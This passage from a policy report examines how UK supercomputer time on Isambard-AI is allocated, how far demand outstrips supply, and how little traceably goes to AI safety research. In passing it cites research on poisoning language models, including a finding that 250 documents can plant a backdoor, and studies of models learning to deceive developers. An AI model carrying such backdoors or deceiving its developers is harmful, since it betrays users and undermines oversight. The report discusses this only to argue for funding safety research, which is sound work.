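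Start-ups have requested more computing time than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Applicants tend to request more when someone else is paying, so this total overstates what they would buy at full price. Still, London Economics found that the resource had enough capacity for its early users but that demand was starting to reach its limits, mainly because of these companies.

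Several commentators think the government should be doing more for businesses. *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* (Sherman, 2026) argued that Britain needs control over computing, not just partnerships, to build competitive companies. *Britain has AI talent, but what about the compute?* (Shapps and Marks, 2026), co-written by the former Conservative minister Grant Shapps, made a similar complaint on behalf of British firms. The trade association techUK (2025) welcomed the Roadmap but blamed inconsistent policy for worsening the shortage. According to the Roadmap, most public research machines would reach the end of their lives within eighteen months, so some of the promised spending will only replace existing capacity.

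No realistic British budget would satisfy someone who wants the public sector to keep up with the leading companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) predicted that by the end of the decade only a handful of countries would have the necessary money, computing and electricity. Kendall seems to accept this. In January 2026 she said of data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

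Safety researchers need much less than that. If the government reaches its target, 5% of the AI Research Resource will supply as much computing as all of Isambard-AI does today, enough for more than 2,000 training runs a year like Geodesic's. Their share of the resource matters more to them than whether the expansion is tenfold or twentyfold.

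## Who gets time on the machines

Time on Isambard-AI is free, so it has to be rationed. UKRI and the science department (DSIT until July 2026, then BIST) run most of the calls for applications, while the Sovereign AI Unit and AISI allocate their own shares. Of the main calls since January 2025, only the first mentioned AI safety by name, and none was for safety research alone.

### How far an award goes

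Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours). An award of 1 million GPU-hours is about 2% of that, enough to run 114 chips continuously for a year.

Olson reported in December 2026 that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, or about 43 million GPU-hours a year. That is high for a supercomputer, and well above Baskerville's 82% in 2022. Utilisation figures usually count a chip as busy once the queue has assigned it to a job, even if the program uses it poorly. At 90% utilisation, Isambard-AI's lifetime cost falls to between £1.16 and £1.40 per GPU-hour.

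The table lists the main routes to machine time. Its last column gives the subject in each call that comes closest to AI safety.

| Route | Largest award (GPU-hours) | Who chooses | Closest subject to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, January 2025 | no figure given | DSIT panel | AI safety, as an example |
| Sovereign AI call for researchers, June 2025 | no figure given | independent AI researchers | fundamental AI research |
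| Gateway, rolling | 10,000 | officials, with a lottery | robustness, bias, explanations |
| Innovator, November 2025 | 150,000 | other applicants, with a lottery | new algorithms |
| AI for Science, November 2025 | 1 million | independent panel | AI-driven discovery |
| Open access, June 2026 | 1.4 million | other applicants, with a lottery | AI for scientific discovery |
| Sovereign AI start-ups, 2026 | 1 million | Sovereign AI Unit | "trust & assurance" |

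### The two calls of early 2025

UKRI opened the early-access call on 14 January 2025, while engineers were still testing both machines. Any researcher or company in the UK could apply. The operators checked whether each project was technically feasible, and a DSIT panel made sure the chosen projects covered a range of topics.

The call, UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025), favoured projects that served the government's five "missions" (economic growth, the NHS, safer streets, opportunity and clean energy). Its three examples were applying large models to a science such as biology, building "autonomous scientists" (AI systems that think up hypotheses and code their own experiments), and basic AI research "such as in AI safety or novel architectures". The mention of safety is brief, and automated scientists could speed up AI development as easily as they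 could make it safer. Still, a safety team could cite the call's wording as evidence that its work was welcome.

In the next call, on 30 June 2025, the Sovereign AI Unit gave researchers one week to apply for short projects. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) listed four priorities: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. Within fundamental AI research, the unit particularly wanted projects on "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots or other physical machines. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Applicants had to show that they had already done advanced AI research on GPUs and that a shortage of chips, rather than expertise, was holding them back.

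A university group working on safety could have applied under fundamental research, or perhaps national security. But the call was open only to universities and public research organisations, so a non-profit like Geodesic Research was not eligible.

### Small awards

The easiest way onto the machines is the Gateway route, which is open all year to universities, companies and other organisations. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. A member of the UKRI and BIST team quickly reviews each application, and successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. If good applications request more hours than are available, officials draw lots, giving priority to people who have not used the machines before.

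UKRI's guidance for this route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, suggests topics such as algorithms that resist deliberate attacks, explain their decisions or detect bias. Many safety researchers work on the first two. Applicants must also explain how their project supports the industrial strategy, the government's missions or another policy priority. That shouldn't be hard for a safety project, since the government has its own institute for the subject.

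Whether 10,000 GPU-hours is enough depends on the experiment. It is enough to train two models with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens each, or to run hundreds of short final training stages like the ones Geodesic tested, which take about 26 GPU-hours each. But it is only half of what one complete Geodesic run needs. Users who have used more than 90% of their hours can ask for another 5,000, which would still leave them short of a complete run. Small and medium-sized businesses can get 20,000 GPU-hours through a similar route called Rapid Access, but UKRI reserves it for developing AI products that are not yet on the market.

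The Innovator route was a better fit for safety researchers who train models from scratch. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* listed a range of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours per project over six months. The upper limit would have been enough for seven Geodesic runs. The assessment also rewarded projects that advanced the understanding of AI itself, without tying them to a particular science. However, the call had only 2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for 13 to 40 projects.

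By summer 2026 the Innovator route was no longer available. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* listed three routes: Gateway, Rapid Access and a new open-access call. The new call covered the Innovator route's subjects but grouped them under scientific discovery.

### Large awards, mostly for science

In November 2025 the government offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours per project for work in materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) also invited projects on AI for scientific discovery in general, and was open to universities, businesses and charities. UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours for the call, enough for eight awards of the maximum size.

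The open-access call of June 2026 had the same budget and nearly the same list of subjects, but a wider range of award sizes, from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours. The largest award would use about 3% of Isambard-AI for a year, or 6% for six months. University applicants had to be lecturers or the equivalent, so doctoral students, and probably many postdoctoral researchers, could not lead projects.

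Applicants reviewed one another's proposals. According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, each was assigned up to five, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own chance of an award. Officials divided the reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. They planned to sort the proposals into three tiers and give no hours to the bottom one. The top tier would receive hours first, and officials would draw lots if there were not enough hours for everyone in a tier.

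This method is quick and saves UKRI from recruiting a large panel, and a lottery is a reasonable way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't separate. It may be harder on safety researchers, because most of the other applicants to a call about fusion and medicine are unlikely to know what a good safety experiment looks like. A safety proposal also has to meet the first criterion, fit with the priority areas. Its best option is "AI for scientific discovery", which the guidance says includes new algorithms and software tools, but a study of whether models learn to deceive their developers would be an awkward fit.

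One of the call's four criteria concerns ethics and responsible research. Applicants must identify the ethical issues in their own project and explain how they will manage them, so a careful cancer researcher could score as well on it as someone studying AI risk.

Businesses, unlike universities, have to cover part of a project's cost themselves, because free machine time counts as a subsidy. Machine time can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small company's feasibility study, or 45% if the company is developing a product. A small company that receives £70,000 worth of time for a feasibility study therefore has to put in at least £30,000 of its own money.

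Officials kept the right, in both the Innovator and open-access calls, to pause a project if a high-priority project or an urgent national need required the machine. This gives them a way to provide the "priority access" that ministers promised their AI risk team in 2023. If AISI needed several hundred chips to test a new open-weight model, officials could pause other projects to free them. They haven't said whether AISI's work counts as high priority under this rule, or whether they have ever paused a project for this reason.

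### Start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Unit

Besides investing in companies from its £500 million budget, the Sovereign AI Unit can give a company up to 1 million GPU-hours, whether or not it has bought shares in it. The unit announced its first six awards on 16 April 2026:

- Prima Mente, which builds AI models of biology to study brain diseases;
- Cosine, which makes coding agents for defence and regulated industries;
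- Cursive, which develops agents that keep learning while people use them;
- Doubleword, which helps businesses run AI models more cheaply;
- Twig Bio, which uses AI to design microbes for manufacturing;
- Odyssey, which trains models to predict how the physical world behaves.

If all six received the maximum, they would use up to 13% of a year's capacity on Isambard-AI. In return, some gave the unit a right of first refusal on future investment, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The public could therefore share in the profits if one of these companies does well. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that the university's technical staff were already helping the winners get started.

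None of the six is a safety company. Doubleword comes closest, since part of its business is helping customers run and audit models on their own systems. Cursive's work could make evaluation harder, because a test of an agent that keeps learning goes out of date as the agent changes.

The unit judges applicants on strategic value to the UK, technical quality, growth prospects and how much computing they need. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as one of six focus areas, so a company that sells safety testing could apply. Winners must pass background checks and obey the law, and the offer specifically mentions copyright. The offer doesn't require them to test their models for dangerous abilities, although Davies and Vipra had suggested making safety testing a condition of using public computers.

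The share of Isambard-AI that goes to these companies is uncertain. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the offer at around £20 million a year when it opened in March 2026. At £2 per GPU-hour, that would be 10 million hours, or about a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. In June Sovereign AI announced that it was doubling the amount, which would bring the share to about two-fifths. But in December Olson put the share for all companies, including those that got time through other routes, at roughly a quarter. The extra time may not have reached the companies by then, or officials may value an hour at well over £2.

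Even two-fifths of the machine would not meet the demand. The unit's roughly 200 applicants requested an average of about 335,000 GPU-hours each. The unit has now closed the round.

The size of Prima Mente's project is also puzzling. The University of Bristol says the company's latest model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 80 trillion tokens, using an award of 1 million GPU-hours. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that training would take about 34 million GPU-hours on these chips, or more than eight months on the entire machine. The figures can all be right only if the model uses a small part of its weights for each token, as many recent models do, or if the company counted its data differently.

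Small and medium-sized businesses got another chance at computing time in July 2026, when the UK government's *Cloud access call* offered about 20 of them up to £400,000 each in credits for commercial cloud computing. At £2 per GPU-hour, the maximum award would rent 200,000 hours, more than the Innovator route had allowed. The call was open for a week. Universities and charities could not apply, which is a pity because some safety researchers would find cloud credits more convenient than a supercomputer.

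### What the first evaluation found

London Economics carried out a "baseline" evaluation, which records how a programme starts so that later evaluators can make comparisons. The consultants examined how the government set up the AI Research Resource and its first period of operation, and surveyed its users. They drew on the November 2025 world rankings, so they were still working on the evaluation at least four months after the full Isambard-AI opened.

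According to Salmon, universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Two-fifths of users reported new products and services. According to the evaluation, the programme also improved the skills of the people who run the computers and made it easier for universities and companies to work together.

Salmon's account of the evaluation does not mention AI safety, though officials had included "safer AI" among the programme's objectives when they commissioned it. Safety would be hard to measure with a survey about new products anyway, because useful safety research doesn't always produce one. For example, Souly and colleagues' discovery that 250 documents can plant a backdoor is useful but isn't a product or a service.

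A later survey, from May 2026, dealt more directly with what the machines had made possible. Olson reported that 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access. The figure is believable for large training runs, but the users again had an interest in keeping the service, and the survey left out everyone whose application had failed.

UKRI's lotteries could provide much better evidence. When officials draw lots between equally good proposals, the winners and losers differ only by luck, so an evaluator could follow both groups to see how many of the losers did the work anyway. The government seems to intend something similar for its cloud pilot, where it expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in the evaluation too.

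### A thousand projects, or 414

The University of Bristol counted around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year. London Economics' evaluation counted 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Dawn, but it covered an earlier period and included only university projects. Bristol's count runs to the summer of 2026 and includes companies and other users. One research group could also account for several projects in a year, because a Gateway award lasts only three months.

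The government's figure of more than 350 projects on Dawn by January 2026 doesn't fit easily with either. If all of those had been university projects within the AI Research Resource, London Economics' count would leave only about 60 for Isambard-AI. Cambridge probably included work from before the official opening, or projects that had reached Dawn by other routes.

A thousand projects sharing 43 million GPU-hours would get an average of 43,000 each, but the projects Bristol has described vary enormously in size:

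| Project | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Air pollution model for the UK | about 400 |
| More than 600 models for financial forecasting | 50,000 |
| Understanding human movement from video | 180,000 |
| Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish | over 500,000 |
| Prima Mente's biological model | 1 million |

The average is more than four times the limit for a Gateway award, so the large projects must be using most of the machine. This fits the Compute Roadmap, which favours such projects.

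The two sources also disagree about whether there is enough computing time. London Economics found enough capacity for the early users, but Bristol says that in every call so far, applicants have asked for more time than was available, and Olson reported that some asked for ten times as much. Both could be true, because each call has a fixed budget of hours, so officials can turn applicants away while some chips are idle, and because many of the evaluation's users arrived before the start-ups did. The machine is now over 90% full.

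Olson asked Simon McIntosh-Smith why his centre doesn't charge for time when so many people want it. He replied that charging would push out some socially valuable projects. Safety research would probably be among them, since a university group studying backdoors has no customers to pass the cost on to.

### How much of the time goes to safety research

Neither the government nor the operators have published a figure for this. By Olson's breakdown, about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and one-quarter to companies, which leaves nothing for government bodies. AISI's work may count as academic, or the breakdown may leave it out.

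About 366,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of a year's maximum capacity, can be traced to safety research. Geodesic's study of stories about AI used about 80,000 GPU-hours, and AISI then gave the group time equivalent to roughly 286,000 more for early 2026. The total assumes that AISI's allocation was for Isambard-AI and that the group used all of it. If the main poisoning experiment also ran in Bristol, which is doubtful, the share would rise to about 1.1%.

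Safety research's real share is almost certainly higher, because AISI staff use the machine regularly and some university groups must have obtained time through the Gateway or Innovator routes. It is hard to say how much higher. To reach 5%, safety researchers would need about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, more than six times the traceable amount.

Two of the ten projects that Bristol featured were about AI safety, but the university chose the ten to show the range of work on the machine, so they are not a representative sample.

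UKRI asks applicants to its calls what their projects are about and how many GPU-hours they want, so it could work out how much time it has awarded for safety research without collecting new data. AISI would have to supply the figure for its dedicated share, which is the only machine time the government has set aside for safety.
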